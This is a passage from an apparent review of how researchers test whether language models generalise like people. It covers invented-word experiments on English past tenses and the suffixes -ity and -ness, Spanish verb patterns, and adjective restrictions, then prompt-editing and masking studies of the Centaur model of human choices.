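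- Verbs ending in *t* or *d* take *-ed*, as *want*, *need* and *start* do. This gives *gleeded*.
- An "ee" sound between *r* or *l* and a final *d* becomes a short "e", as in *read*, *lead* and *breed*. This gives *gled*.

Each rule has a confidence score based on how often it works and how many verbs it could apply to. A past-tense form gets the same score as the rule that produces it.

Albright and Hayes used these scores to choose their invented verbs. Some verbs fell under a very reliable rule for regular forms, some under a reliable rule for irregular forms, some under both and some under neither. The researchers checked beforehand that the verbs sounded ordinary, so that odd sounds would not affect the answers. In one experiment, people heard the verbs and produced their past tenses. In another, they also rated suggested forms, such as *scrided*, *scrode* and *scrid* for *scride*.

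People treated the four groups of verbs differently even when they used regular past tenses, which a single rule for all regular verbs would not predict. Albright and Hayes also tested a program that used only analogy and concluded that many rules of varying reliability explained people's answers better than analogy did.

### Twenty networks with the same training

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, used the same invented verbs to test a neural network. They had trained it to turn the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense, using most of a list of 4,039 English verbs. For each invented verb, they compared the network's probability for each past-tense form with how often people had produced that form. The correlation was 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, while Albright and Hayes's rules had correlations of 0.35 and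 0.36. They concluded that such networks learn the past tense correctly and often behave as people do.

These correlations came from a single trained network. Training starts from random internal values, so two networks with the same design and data end up slightly different. Corkery and colleagues trained 20 networks, ten on each of two lists of verbs. All 20 learned the real verbs almost perfectly, with average accuracies of 99.8 and 99.5 per cent on the two lists. But their correlations with people on the invented verbs ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell's correlation for regular forms, 0.48, was in the upper part of the range for those forms, and their correlation for irregular forms, 0.45, was above the range for those.

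Part of the instability comes from the measure, a correlation that ranks the regular forms of different verbs against one another. The networks usually gave more than 98 per cent of the probability to one form. For *nold*, one network gave *nolded* a probability of 0.987 and *nelt* 0.012. A change from 0.987 to 0.991 can move *nolded* past the regular forms of many other verbs. But the measure cannot explain all of the instability, because the networks also ranked the forms of a single verb differently. They nearly always agreed on the most probable past tense, but rarely on the second.

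To test whether each network is more like one participant than like the average person, Corkery and colleagues trained 50 networks and pooled their answers. The pooled answers had a correlation with people's answers of 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular ones. Albright and Hayes's rules fitted people better than the networks did on six of eight measures, which covered both the forms people produced and the ratings they gave.

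Stopping the training early improved the fit. After 10 of the 100 passes through the data, the correlations averaged 0.47 and 0.50, but the networks then got only 6.5 per cent of the real irregular verbs right. A network that gets so few irregular past tenses right is a poor model of an adult speaker, even if it matches people's answers on invented verbs such as *nold*.

The 20 networks may all have used the same process and differed only in the details of what they stored. But their nearly identical performance on real verbs did not determine how they would treat new ones. A researcher who had trained only one network could have correctly reported a correlation of 0.15 or 0.56. The same problem affects tests of large language models, because few researchers can afford to retrain one from a different random start.

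Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, did not solve the problem either. In *How do we get there?*, Ma and Gao (2022) trained them on the past tense. Their main models got at least 93 per cent of unfamiliar regular verbs right, but the models' results correlated only weakly with people's on Albright and Hayes's invented verbs.

### Fitting both rivals to GPT-J's training data

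Hofmann and colleagues studied an existing language model, GPT-J, and asked which rival's answers it matched. They tested the endings *-ity* and *-ness*, which turn adjectives into nouns, as in *sensitivity* and *selfishness*. Adjectives in *-able* usually take *-ity* and those in *-ish* take *-ness*, but adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* are divided between the two. The researchers invented 200 adjectives, 50 with each of these four endings. For each adjective, they measured which noun GPT-J made more probable after each of 12 prompts. Some prompts asked for a noun, while others gave only the adjective and an arrow.

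The competing rule-based model is the Minimal Generalization Learner, Albright and Hayes's program. It starts from pairs such as *sensitive* and *sensitivity* and builds increasingly general rules from what similar pairs have in common. Each rule has a reliability score, which is lower if the rule rests on few examples. For a new adjective, the program applies the most reliable rule that fits.

The analogical rival is the Generalized Context Model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed to explain how people sort things into categories. It stores every pair and forms no rules. For a new adjective *a*, it calculates the support for each ending, roughly as

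support for *-ness* = Σ similarity(*a*, *b*) × weight(*b*),

where the sum covers every stored adjective *b* that has a noun in *-ness*. It does the same for *-ity* and chooses the ending with more support. Because similarity falls off for more distant words, a few very similar adjectives can outweigh many less similar ones.

Both programs can learn from types (distinct words) or tokens (occurrences of those words). In the formula, each word has a weight of 1 for types, or its number of occurrences for tokens. This choice can change which suffix has the majority, as it does for adjectives in *-ous*, where *-ness* leads by types but *-ity* leads by tokens. According to the supporting information for Hofmann and colleagues' preprint, these adjectives have 2,450 different nouns in *-ness* and 1,372 in *-ity*, but the nouns in *-ity* occur about 7.5 million times in total, against 5.9 million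 for those in *-ness*. Earlier research suggests that people generalise by types.

The researchers trained both programs on pairs from GPT-J's training corpus. This removes a weakness of the adjective-noun analogy program, which had far less information than the language model it was meant to explain. The table shows the percentage of GPT-J's choices that each version matched, averaged over the prompts.

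| Adjectives in | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* (*tegornable*) | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| *-ish* (*friquish*) | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| *-ive* (*cormasive*) | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| *-ous* (*momogorous*) | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The first two rows cannot help decide between rules and analogy. All four versions chose *-ity* for every adjective in *-able* and *-ness* for every one in *-ish*, so their scores are the same. Hofmann and colleagues think much of the earlier research has this problem, because it tested language models on very regular patterns, such as subject-verb agreement. Rules and analogy both predict that a model will follow such patterns on new words.

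For adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous*, the token-based analogy program matched GPT-J best. For example, given the invented adjective *pepulative*, the rule program produces *-ity* whether it learned from types or tokens, because it applies the rule that adjectives in *-tive* take *-ity*. Analogy by types also leads to *-ity*, because adjectives in *-lative* have 88 nouns in *-ity* and only 27 in *-ness*. But one of the closest words is *manipulative*, whose noun *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times in the corpus, while *manipulativity* occurs 26 times. These two nouns count equally by types but strongly favour *-ness* by tokens, as do several other close neighbours. The token-based analogy program therefore produced *-ness*, as did GPT-J.

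### How strong is the evidence against rules?

The results for the invented adjectives are too weak to support Hofmann and colleagues' claim that their findings refute the hypothesis that rules are involved in how GPT-J forms these nouns. The two best scores are 68.8 and 70.3 per cent, where guessing between the two endings would score about 50, so even the better rival fails to predict about three in ten of GPT-J's choices. For *-ive*, the token-based rule program scored 66.2 per cent, which the researchers do not mark as significantly worse than 68.8. The difference is about one adjective out of 50.

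The rule and analogy programs agreed on 54 per cent of the adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous*. If this figure applies to the two token-based versions, they disagreed on about 46 of the 100 adjectives. Because there are only two possible endings, exactly one program matches GPT-J whenever they disagree. The scores in the table then imply that analogy matched GPT-J on about 26 of these adjectives and rules on about 20. If each adjective counts as one observation, 46 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven nearly half the time. Treating the 12 prompts as separate observations would give more data, and the researchers report a significant difference for *-ous* alone. But repeating a question about the same 50 adjectives gives limited evidence about other adjectives.

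Some of GPT-J's answers match neither program's. It used *-ness* for about 11 per cent of the adjectives ending in *-able*, where both programs always used *-ity*. With one prompt, it also produced *turgeishity* and *prienishity*, although no noun ending in *-ishity* occurs in its corpus.

Hofmann and colleagues' other main argument concerns real words. GPT-J might use analogy for the mixed classes but a rule for very regular ones such as *-ish*, much as Pinker and Prince proposed for people's past tenses. To test this, they looked at adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the corpus, and measured how much more probability GPT-J assigned to that noun than to the missing one. They compared nouns that occur at most 10 times with nouns that occur more than 100 times. If a rule produces the nouns, they argue, the difference in probability should not depend on how often the noun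 occurs.

An adjective's frequency mattered in all ten classes tested, and with every prompt. The effect was largest where the class was evenly divided between the two endings, and how evenly it was divided accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in the size of the effect. We would expect this from analogy, because if all the neighbours of a word take the same ending, they already determine the choice, and having often read the word itself adds little.

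But this test used nouns from the training data, so it doesn't show how GPT-J treats new words. Training makes frequent words more probable, so GPT-J could store *selfishness* and still apply a rule to *friquish*. Hofmann and colleagues mention this possibility at the start of their paper. Their test excludes it only if we assume, as theories of human language commonly do, that people who have a rule do not also store the forms it produces. That assumption may not hold for GPT-J, because a network with six billion parameters has ample room for both.

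In their study of the past tense, Ma and Gao describe a similar mixture, in which a learner has rules but applies them imperfectly because of noise in its experience, so word frequency also affects its answers. Their networks' accuracy on regular verbs depended mostly on how many different regular verbs were in training, while accuracy on irregular verbs depended more on how often each occurred. They take this as a sign of partial rule learning. Researchers can therefore use frequency effects to argue for or against rules, depending on what they assume a learner with rules would do.

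Hofmann and colleagues do establish that GPT-J stores a great deal about individual words. Across 48,995 real adjectives, it favoured the noun that was more common in its corpus 89.5 per cent of the time. The figure was 84 per cent for adjectives ending in *-ive* and 79 per cent for those ending in *-ous*, where the ending is a poor guide to the noun. These results support analogy as a plausible explanation of GPT-J's answers about new words. They count against the particular rule program in the study, but much less against rules in general.

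### Do people choose the same endings?

Twenty-two English speakers also chose endings for the invented adjectives, and the researchers treated the majority's choice as the right answer. The table shows how often each program and language model matched it.

| | *-ive* | *-ous* |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy, types | 76% | 64% |
| Rules, types | 72% | 56% |
| Analogy, tokens | 70% | 52% |
| Rules, tokens | 68% | 52% |
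| GPT-J | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 40% |

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-J both use analogy, but that people generalise over types (distinct words) and GPT-J over tokens (every occurrence of a word). If so, two processes of the same general kind can give different answers because they count examples differently. GPT-4, a newer and more capable model, matched people less well than GPT-J did.

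The human majority is an unreliable standard for these words, though. Only 11 people judged each adjective, and the preprint reports very low agreement among them for *-ive* and *-ous*. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.096 for *-ive* and 0.054 for *-ous*, compared with 0.899 for *-ish*. If 60 per cent of all English speakers would choose *-ity* for some adjective, a group of 11 would have a majority for *-ity* about 75 per cent of the time, and two such groups would have the same majority only 63 per cent of the time. On words like this, a second group of people would match the first no better than GPT-J matched the human majority on *-ive*.

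The low scores for GPT-4 are also uncertain. With 50 adjectives, a model that chose at random would often score 44 per cent, and sometimes 40. The researchers could not obtain GPT-4's probabilities, so they asked it which noun it preferred, and this difference in method may explain part of the gap with GPT-J. The token-based analogy program matched 80 per cent of GPT-4's choices for *-ous* and 50 per cent for *-ive*, while the token-based rule program matched 76 and 48 per cent. The analogy program therefore matched only two more adjectives for *-ous* and one more for *-ive*, which is too few to tell whether GPT-4 uses rules or analogy.

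A separate test supports the idea that people and GPT-J store words differently. People tend to find a rare word such as *precancellation* familiar because they know its parts. Among 2,835 rare words, people gave higher familiarity ratings to those that divide into familiar parts, whereas GPT-J gave such words slightly lower probabilities than the others. Some difference was to be expected, because probability and familiarity are different measures and GPT-J learned to match how often words occur. Pierrehumbert, a member of the team, suggested in an interview (Ravindran, 2025, *Q&As with Janet B. Pierrehumbert*) that lacking a human-like store of words probably contributes to language models' need for so much training data.

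### Spanish verbs and the opposite generalisation

A network can learn a pattern from real words and still extend it differently from people. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026) examines Spanish verbs such as *poner* ("to put"). "I put" is *pongo*, with a *g* that the other ordinary present-tense forms lack (*pones*, *pone*). The present subjunctive forms, used for things like wishes and doubts, all have the *g* too (*ponga*, *pongas*). Neither meaning nor sound explains why the "I" form shares its *g* with the subjunctive.

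The researchers trained small transformers of five designs to produce a third form of a verb from two others. In the most realistic condition, 10 per cent of the training verbs followed the *poner* pattern. Three designs gave grammatical labels such as "subjunctive" the same position in the input wherever they appeared. On real verbs they had not been trained on, these three clearly grouped the "I" form with the subjunctive forms, so they seemed to have learned the pattern.

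The test with invented verbs used 15 items that 107 Spanish speakers had completed in an earlier experiment. Overall, the networks did better than people. They produced the expected stem in 43 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the design, while people did so in 33 per cent. The results for separate forms were very different:

| | "I" form | Subjunctive forms |
|---|---|---|
| People | 37% | 27–29% |
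| Three designs that learned the pattern best | 0–4% | 79–88% |
| Other two designs | 47–50% | 47–50% |

Spanish speakers extended the changed stem most often to the "I" form. The three network designs that did best on real verbs almost never extended it to that form, and extended it to the subjunctive instead. The other two designs treated all the forms alike. No design matched the speakers, but someone who looked only at the overall scores might have concluded that the networks had learned the pattern better than the speakers had.

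Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues point out that the invented verbs alternate between consonants in ways that no Spanish verb does, such as *bus-* and *but-*. The networks may have failed because the consonant change was unfamiliar, not because they could not extend the pattern of forms. People faced the same unfamiliar changes and still favoured the "I" form, so the networks did behave differently from people, but the cause is uncertain. The networks also learned from only 232 verbs per training run, so the result may not apply to large language models.

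### Recognising a restriction without applying it

Speakers also have to learn which combinations to avoid. English speakers say "the sleeping cat" but avoid "the asleep cat", and they also avoid putting *afraid* and similar adjectives before a noun. One explanation, called statistical preemption, is that people repeatedly hear "the cat is asleep" where "the asleep cat" would have done just as well, and infer that others avoid the second phrase for a reason. In a 2011 study, Jeremy Boyd and Adele Goldberg found that people also tend to avoid putting invented adjectives of this kind before a noun, even if they have never heard them used elsewhere.

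Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do the same. They wrote pairs such as "The asneld cat purred softly on the cushion" and "The cat that was asneld purred softly on the cushion", and asked each model which sounded more natural. They repeated the test with an ordinary invented adjective, *blelming*, and with real words. The table gives the percentage of cases in which people or models put the adjective before the noun.

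| | Real, like *asleep* | Real, ordinary | Invented, like *asneld* | Invented, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 78 | 62 | 88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5 | 95 | 75 | 65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.5 | 97.5 | 80 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5 | 97.5 | 70 | 57.5 |

With real words, GPT-5.4 avoided the *asleep* type at least as strongly as people did. With invented words, people still showed a gap of 26 percentage points, but GPT-5.4 showed a gap of 10 points in the other direction. There were 40 items of each kind, so the 10-point gap amounts to four items and could easily be chance. A gap like the one people showed would probably have been visible even with so few items. The human figures come from sentences people produced themselves, so only the direction and rough size of the gaps are comparable.

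The models could classify the new words. When Bonial and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 directly which type each invented adjective was, it correctly classified 19 of 20 words like *asneld* and all 20 ordinary ones. It evidently had the information to avoid "the asneld cat" but did not use it when choosing a sentence.

The models did better at coercion, in which a sentence forces a new reading on a word. If earlier sentences have established that a glempkit is a container, *glempkit* in "He sipped the glempkit" has to mean the contents. The other sentence in each pair forced the reverse reading, from substance to container. GPT-5.4 chose the first kind of sentence 75 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for two human annotators. Bonial and colleagues suggest that coercion is easier because the context supplies the meaning, while preemption requires learning from what people never say.

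This experiment shows a difference between people and models more clearly than it distinguishes rules from analogy. A rule against putting adjectives like *asleep* and *afraid* before nouns would exclude "the asneld cat", and so would analogy with those words. GPT-5.4's answers about real words fit both explanations, but they also fit a third, in which the model has learned where each familiar adjective occurs. Only the results with invented words made the third explanation look more likely than the other two.

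### Choosing items on which the rivals disagree

If a word is invented, the model cannot have recalled the answer for that word. But the word helps decide between two other processes only if they predict different answers for it. *Friquish* and *pepulative* are equally new, though the rule program and the token-based analogy program predict different answers only for *pepulative*.

Researchers can find such items before testing a language model by generating thousands of candidate words, running both programs on them, and keeping mainly those on which the programs disagree. If analogy matches GPT-J on about 56 per cent of such adjectives, as the estimate of 26 to 20 suggests, 400 of them would probably be enough to detect the difference. Another 400 adjectives in *-ish* would not help detect it, though a few items on which the programs agree are still useful for checking that the model can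 do the task at all.

Rules and analogy should disagree in both directions across the test items. For *pepulative*, a model that used analogy by tokens would choose *-ness*, but so would a model that generally tended to choose *-ness*. A fair set therefore needs about equal numbers of adjectives like *pepulative* and adjectives for which rules lead to *-ness* and analogy to *-ity*. The items should otherwise be as ordinary as possible. Albright and Hayes ensured this by checking how their verbs sounded, while the unfamiliar consonants in the Spanish verbs made the networks' failure harder to explain.

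The same approach could help with adjective-noun phrases. A researcher could invent nouns and define them so that what a thing resembles and what it requires lead to different answers:

| Invented noun | Definition | Is a homemade one still one? By analogy | By composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *blick* | a clay disc that counts as a parking permit only if the town council made it | yes, like homemade pottery | no |
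| *dorv* | a greeting card that looks like a banknote and that anyone may make | no, like homemade money | yes |

Judged by the answers composition gives, a model that always says yes to *homemade* would get only the *dorv* right, and one that relied on these resemblances would get both wrong. The researcher would have to fix the measure of similarity in advance. Otherwise, someone could defend analogy by comparing the *blick* to a homemade passport. Because the definitions state what each thing requires, the test would show whether a model can use that information, but not whether it has learned the same kind of information about real nouns such as *money*.

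## Changing the prompt to see what the answer depends on

People give different answers to questions about homemade bread and homemade money, even when only the noun differs. A model that uses the same information should also change its answer when the noun changes. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model by editing the prompt. They can remove some information and see whether the model's answers still match people's, or replace it and see whether the answers change as people's do.

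Suppose a researcher replaced the noun in each of Ross and colleagues' 798 questions with *thing*. If a model's answers still matched people's as well as before, the nouns could not have contributed to the match. The majority baseline, for example, would score exactly the same. The pairs of settings in the model study, such as the two for *fake concert*, also test models by replacing part of the prompt, and the best models changed their answers about as reliably as people did.

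Researchers have made both kinds of edit to test Centaur.

### What Centaur can predict

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. They wrote out each person's session as text. In a gardening experiment, for example, the text begins with instructions for planting or rejecting trees, then describes each tree, the key the participant pressed and the points that followed. They trained the model to predict only the participant's responses within this text.

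The researchers trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its score is the average of −ln p (the negative log-likelihood), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives two options equal probability scores ln 2, or 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without this training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 per cent for the choice people made. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

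It also did well on experiments that were not in its training data:

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar type of task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helped predict how long people took to make it. Binz and colleagues wrote in *Nature* in 2025 that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behavior in any experiment expressible in natural language".

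This is much broader evidence than a match on one set of phrases. A table of stored answers could not produce these scores, because the participants and some of the tasks were new. But the scores do not show which parts of the text the predictions depended on.

### Predicting a choice from earlier choices

The text includes every choice the participant has made so far, and these alone can predict the next one well. If someone repeats their previous choice 80 per cent of the time, a rule that always gives that choice a probability of 0.8 scores −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2), or 0.50. This is well below the 0.69 for guessing, even though the rule uses no information about the task.

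Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated the task information from the choice history to test whether Centaur does something similar. Centaur still outperformed the specialised models when the prompt described no task. In other tasks, where they removed the choice history instead, it underperformed.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, edited the prompts for four tasks on which Centaur had done especially well. They tried three versions:

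- the record of the trials without the instructions
- only the keys the participant had pressed
- the record of the trials with a misleading instruction, which told the model always to answer J

Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it was given only the keys. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But each edit made Centaur's predictions significantly worse on every task, so it must have been using some of the information that the edits removed.

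Beating the specialised models is also a low standard on these tasks. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, list the published scores alongside the score for giving every option the same probability:

| Task | Centaur | Specialised model | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Multi-task reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
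| Multiple-cue judgement | 1.12 | 1.92 | 2.20 |
| Choosing among many related options | 1.83 | 2.76 | 3.40 |

In the gardening task, the specialised model does worse than guessing, so Centaur could lose most of its accuracy and still score higher. Comparing Centaur's score on the changed prompt with its score on the full prompt is more informative.

Removing the instructions may remove very little information. Someone who reads that rejecting a leafy tree earned nothing and that planting it would have earned 50 points can work out most of the rules of the gardening task.

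The misleading instruction has a different problem. Centaur was trained to predict what a participant will do, and the participant in the record also pressed keys other than J. A person who fully understood the instruction to answer J would still sensibly disregard it when predicting the next choice.

### Letting the model supply its own history

In these tests, any earlier choices in the prompt came from a real participant. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) also tested the model with its own earlier choices in the prompt. The model reads the instructions, makes a choice, receives the outcome and continues from there.

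A system can predict choices well and still fail this test. Suppose someone makes 100 choices between two slot machines and changes machines only three times. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice would be correct for 96 of the 99 choices after the first. If the same rule were used to play, it would stay with its first machine forever, even after that machine stopped paying.

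Namazova and colleagues included a similar task, in which one machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the two swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted a learner's choices better than Llama did, but when it played on its own it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed machines. Llama's own play was closer to the learner's. The learner was a standard computer model of learning, so this result is only indirect evidence about people.

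The second task did use human data. People explore an uncertain option more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they have more time to benefit from what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model, but when it played the task itself, it did not explore more when it had more choices left. In a third task, a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur predicted people's choices less well than the specialised model and made many more errors than people when it did the test itself.

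The second result seems to conflict with the original paper, in which Binz and colleagues found that Centaur explored about as much as people did in the same kind of task. The results may differ partly because Binz and colleagues estimated how much players valued information, while Namazova and colleagues counted how often players chose the better option.

We would expect a model that relies too much on repetition to fail to adapt, as Centaur does. But a single odd choice can also lead to a history unlike any in the training data, which may make later choices worse. Poor play is therefore good evidence that Centaur is an unreliable substitute for participants, but weaker evidence about what it uses to predict them.

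### Masking what people saw and were told

Oh and Gobet tested the shortcut explanation on more experiments. They trained fourteen smaller models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same data as Centaur. Several of those with 3 to 8 billion parameters predicted new participants' behavior about as well as Centaur.

They then edited the prompts for 32 experiments, and analysed the results for eight of the models on 27 of them. The other five had mixed or continuous answers, for which there is no clear chance level. To measure how much predictive accuracy survived an edit, they used

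R = (ln k − edited score)/(ln k − original score),

where k is the number of options and ln k is the score for guessing. Suppose a model scores 0.45 on a task with two options and 0.57 after an edit. Then R is (0.69 − 0.57)/(0.69 − 0.45), or 0.5, so the model has lost half of its advantage over guessing. The averages were:

| Prompt | R |
|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
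| Content masked, with phrases like "some points" or "a shape" in place of the details | −0.12 |
| Only the earlier choices and the permitted answers | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions made the models only slightly worse, as Liu and Ding had found. But masking what participants saw and what happened after each choice made the models worse than guessing, even though the earlier choices remained in the prompt.

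Masking accounts for 75.7 per cent of the total drop between the first and last rows of the table. The abstract describes this as destroying 75.7 per cent of learned information. As a share of the original advantage over guessing, the loss at this step is larger, at 96 per cent (from 0.84 to −0.12). Not all of that advantage came from training on Psych-101, because the models could already predict some choices beforehand.

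The result is strong evidence against a pure shortcut, because masking everything else would have made no difference if the models had used only the earlier choices. Xie and Zhu found that choice history was enough on two tasks. Oh and Gobet confirm this for the same two tasks, but not for the average experiment.

Part of the drop may have occurred because the masked prompts were unlike anything in the training data, though, rather than because information was missing. The unfamiliar wording may have disrupted the models' predictions, much as invented words did in the tests of T5. A model can score zero by giving every option equal probability, so a model that scores below zero must be confident in wrong answers. Losing information does not by itself cause that overconfidence. A useful control would replace 50 points with 20 instead of with "some points", and check whether the predictions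 change in the right direction.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of the earlier trials. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects. The order of the trials carried no information, and shuffling them barely changed the models' predictions. In another, people chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling these trials did change the predictions. The models therefore responded to order when it carried information, though this comparison covers only one experiment of each kind.

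These findings apply mainly to the kinds of experiment in the training data, where all fourteen models with the extra training beat the best model without it. Only three of the fourteen did so on 18 experiments from outside the collection.

### Small changes in wording, large changes in meaning

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) replaced information in the prompt instead of masking it. They started from a 2023 finding that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's at 0.95. They then changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by altering a few words in each, or sometimes a single letter.

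They then asked 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four language models, including Centaur, rated both versions. The instructions told people and models alike that any strange wording was intentional. Here are some of the average ratings before and after the change:

| Action | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
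| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner → its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

The first three changes hardly affected GPT-4o mini's ratings. The fourth did, but the model still rated killing rats unethical, while people on average found it acceptable.

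Across all 30 scenarios, people's ratings changed much more than the models':

| | Average change in rating | Correlation between original and reworded ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 0.54 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.99 |

Each model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more on the original scenarios, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. The first result is less impressive than it looks, because people rated the original scenarios as either clearly bad (below −1.9) or clearly good (above 2.3), so a model could get a high correlation just by telling the two groups apart. The rewording moved many scenarios towards the middle of the scale, where a model also has to judge how good or bad each one is.

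Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalise by similarity of wording, not of meaning. In the terms of the scarf example, this would be a crude analogy, in which a model carries over its answer about shaming an elder to a sentence that differs by one letter. The conclusion fits GPT-4o mini best. Llama and Centaur changed their ratings about half as much as people did, so they must have taken some account of the new meanings. Their correlations in the last column do not differ significantly from people's after correction for multiple tests, but a separate analysis did find that the relation between original and reworded ratings was different for people than for Llama or Centaur.

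Training on millions of human choices made almost no difference here, since Centaur's results are very close to Llama's. All four models are old, and current ones may well respond differently to *shame* and *shave*. The method would still be useful for testing them with scenarios that are not in any published paper.

### Prediction without a theory

Psychologists disagree about what Centaur's success contributes to their field, even if the model uses the right information. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) welcome the dataset and the scale of the collaboration, but argue that because Centaur comes without a proposed mechanism, it leads away from the unified theory of cognition its makers hope for.

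In their best argument, Orr and colleagues note that no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or to find a memory easier to recall as time passes. They think Centaur could learn to reproduce either pattern if the data contained it. If so, its success with real data does little to explain why people's memory works the way it does.

*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026), a later paper by the same group, argues that Centaur performs one task rather than 160, which is to continue a story about a participant in an experiment. This accurately describes Centaur's training and helps explain why it might ignore an instruction to answer J, but it is too general to show how Centaur produces its predictions. Continuing a story about slot machines may require different steps from continuing one about gardening, just as a person could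 use different methods to predict what happens in two novels.

Da Pelo and colleagues also object to inferring shared mechanisms from Centaur's fit, and they tried to match that fit with five language models that had not been trained on Psych-101. They gave the models an example of how rewards worked in the spaceship task. The models' predictions came close to Centaur's reported score, and some of the differences were not significant. If this result holds, a good fit on this task does not depend on Centaur's training on Psych-101. However, the researchers could not obtain the models' probabilities, so they estimated them by asking each question 150 times at a temperature of 0. At that setting, a model nearly always repeats its top answer, so the estimates may be far from the real probabilities. Da Pelo and colleagues caution against a strict comparison.

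Oh and Gobet agree that models like Centaur are not theories of cognition, but think they can help researchers improve theories by estimating how much of people's behaviour is predictable. Suppose guessing scores 0.69 on a task where lower is better, the best theory scores 0.60, and a model like Centaur scores 0.45. The model improves on guessing by 0.24 and the theory by only 0.09, so the theory leaves much of the predictable behaviour unexplained. If the theory had scored 0.46 instead, most of the remaining variation might be noise.

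Oh and Gobet cite an example from the game four-in-a-row. Researchers trained networks on 82.8 million moves and compared the networks' predictions with those of a theory of how people plan. The comparison exposed systematic errors in the theory that the researchers could not have detected from the raw data alone.

This use of Centaur is compatible with Orr and colleagues' main objection because the model need not work as people do, as long as it uses the information that people had. If a model predicts choices from a participant's habit of pressing the same key, then outperforming a theory of planning does not show that the theory is wrong. The masking experiments therefore matter even to researchers who only want a good predictor.

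### The same information used differently

Two systems can depend on the same information and use it in different ways. Suppose one slot-machine player keeps a running average of what each machine has paid, while another stays after every win and switches after every loss. Hiding the payouts would disrupt both strategies. The two players would often make the same choices, but after nine wins and then a loss on one machine, the first would probably stay and the second would switch.

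A model and a person could likewise use the same information differently when they judge an adjective-noun phrase. Suppose both are told that anyone in a certain town may print money and every shop must accept it, and are then asked whether homemade money is still money there. Most people would probably say yes. If the model answered no without this information and yes with it, it would have to be using the information. It might be combining the meaning of *homemade* with the town's looser requirements for money, or carrying over the answer from local currencies described in its training data.

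## Removing training data and altering the model's internals

If a model's answer about money in that town came from descriptions of local currencies in its training data, a model trained without those descriptions should answer differently. Researchers can test this kind of claim by deleting the relevant text and training a new model. They can also alter the existing model's internal activity while it answers.

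### Deleting examples and training again

In filtered-corpus training, researchers delete the training sentences that they think support a behaviour, train a new model on the rest, and test whether the behaviour survives. Because losing any data can make a model worse, they also train a control model on a corpus with the same amount of other text removed. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) applies the method to many English constructions. Its small models generally lost little accuracy, so they could not have been relying on memorised examples alone.

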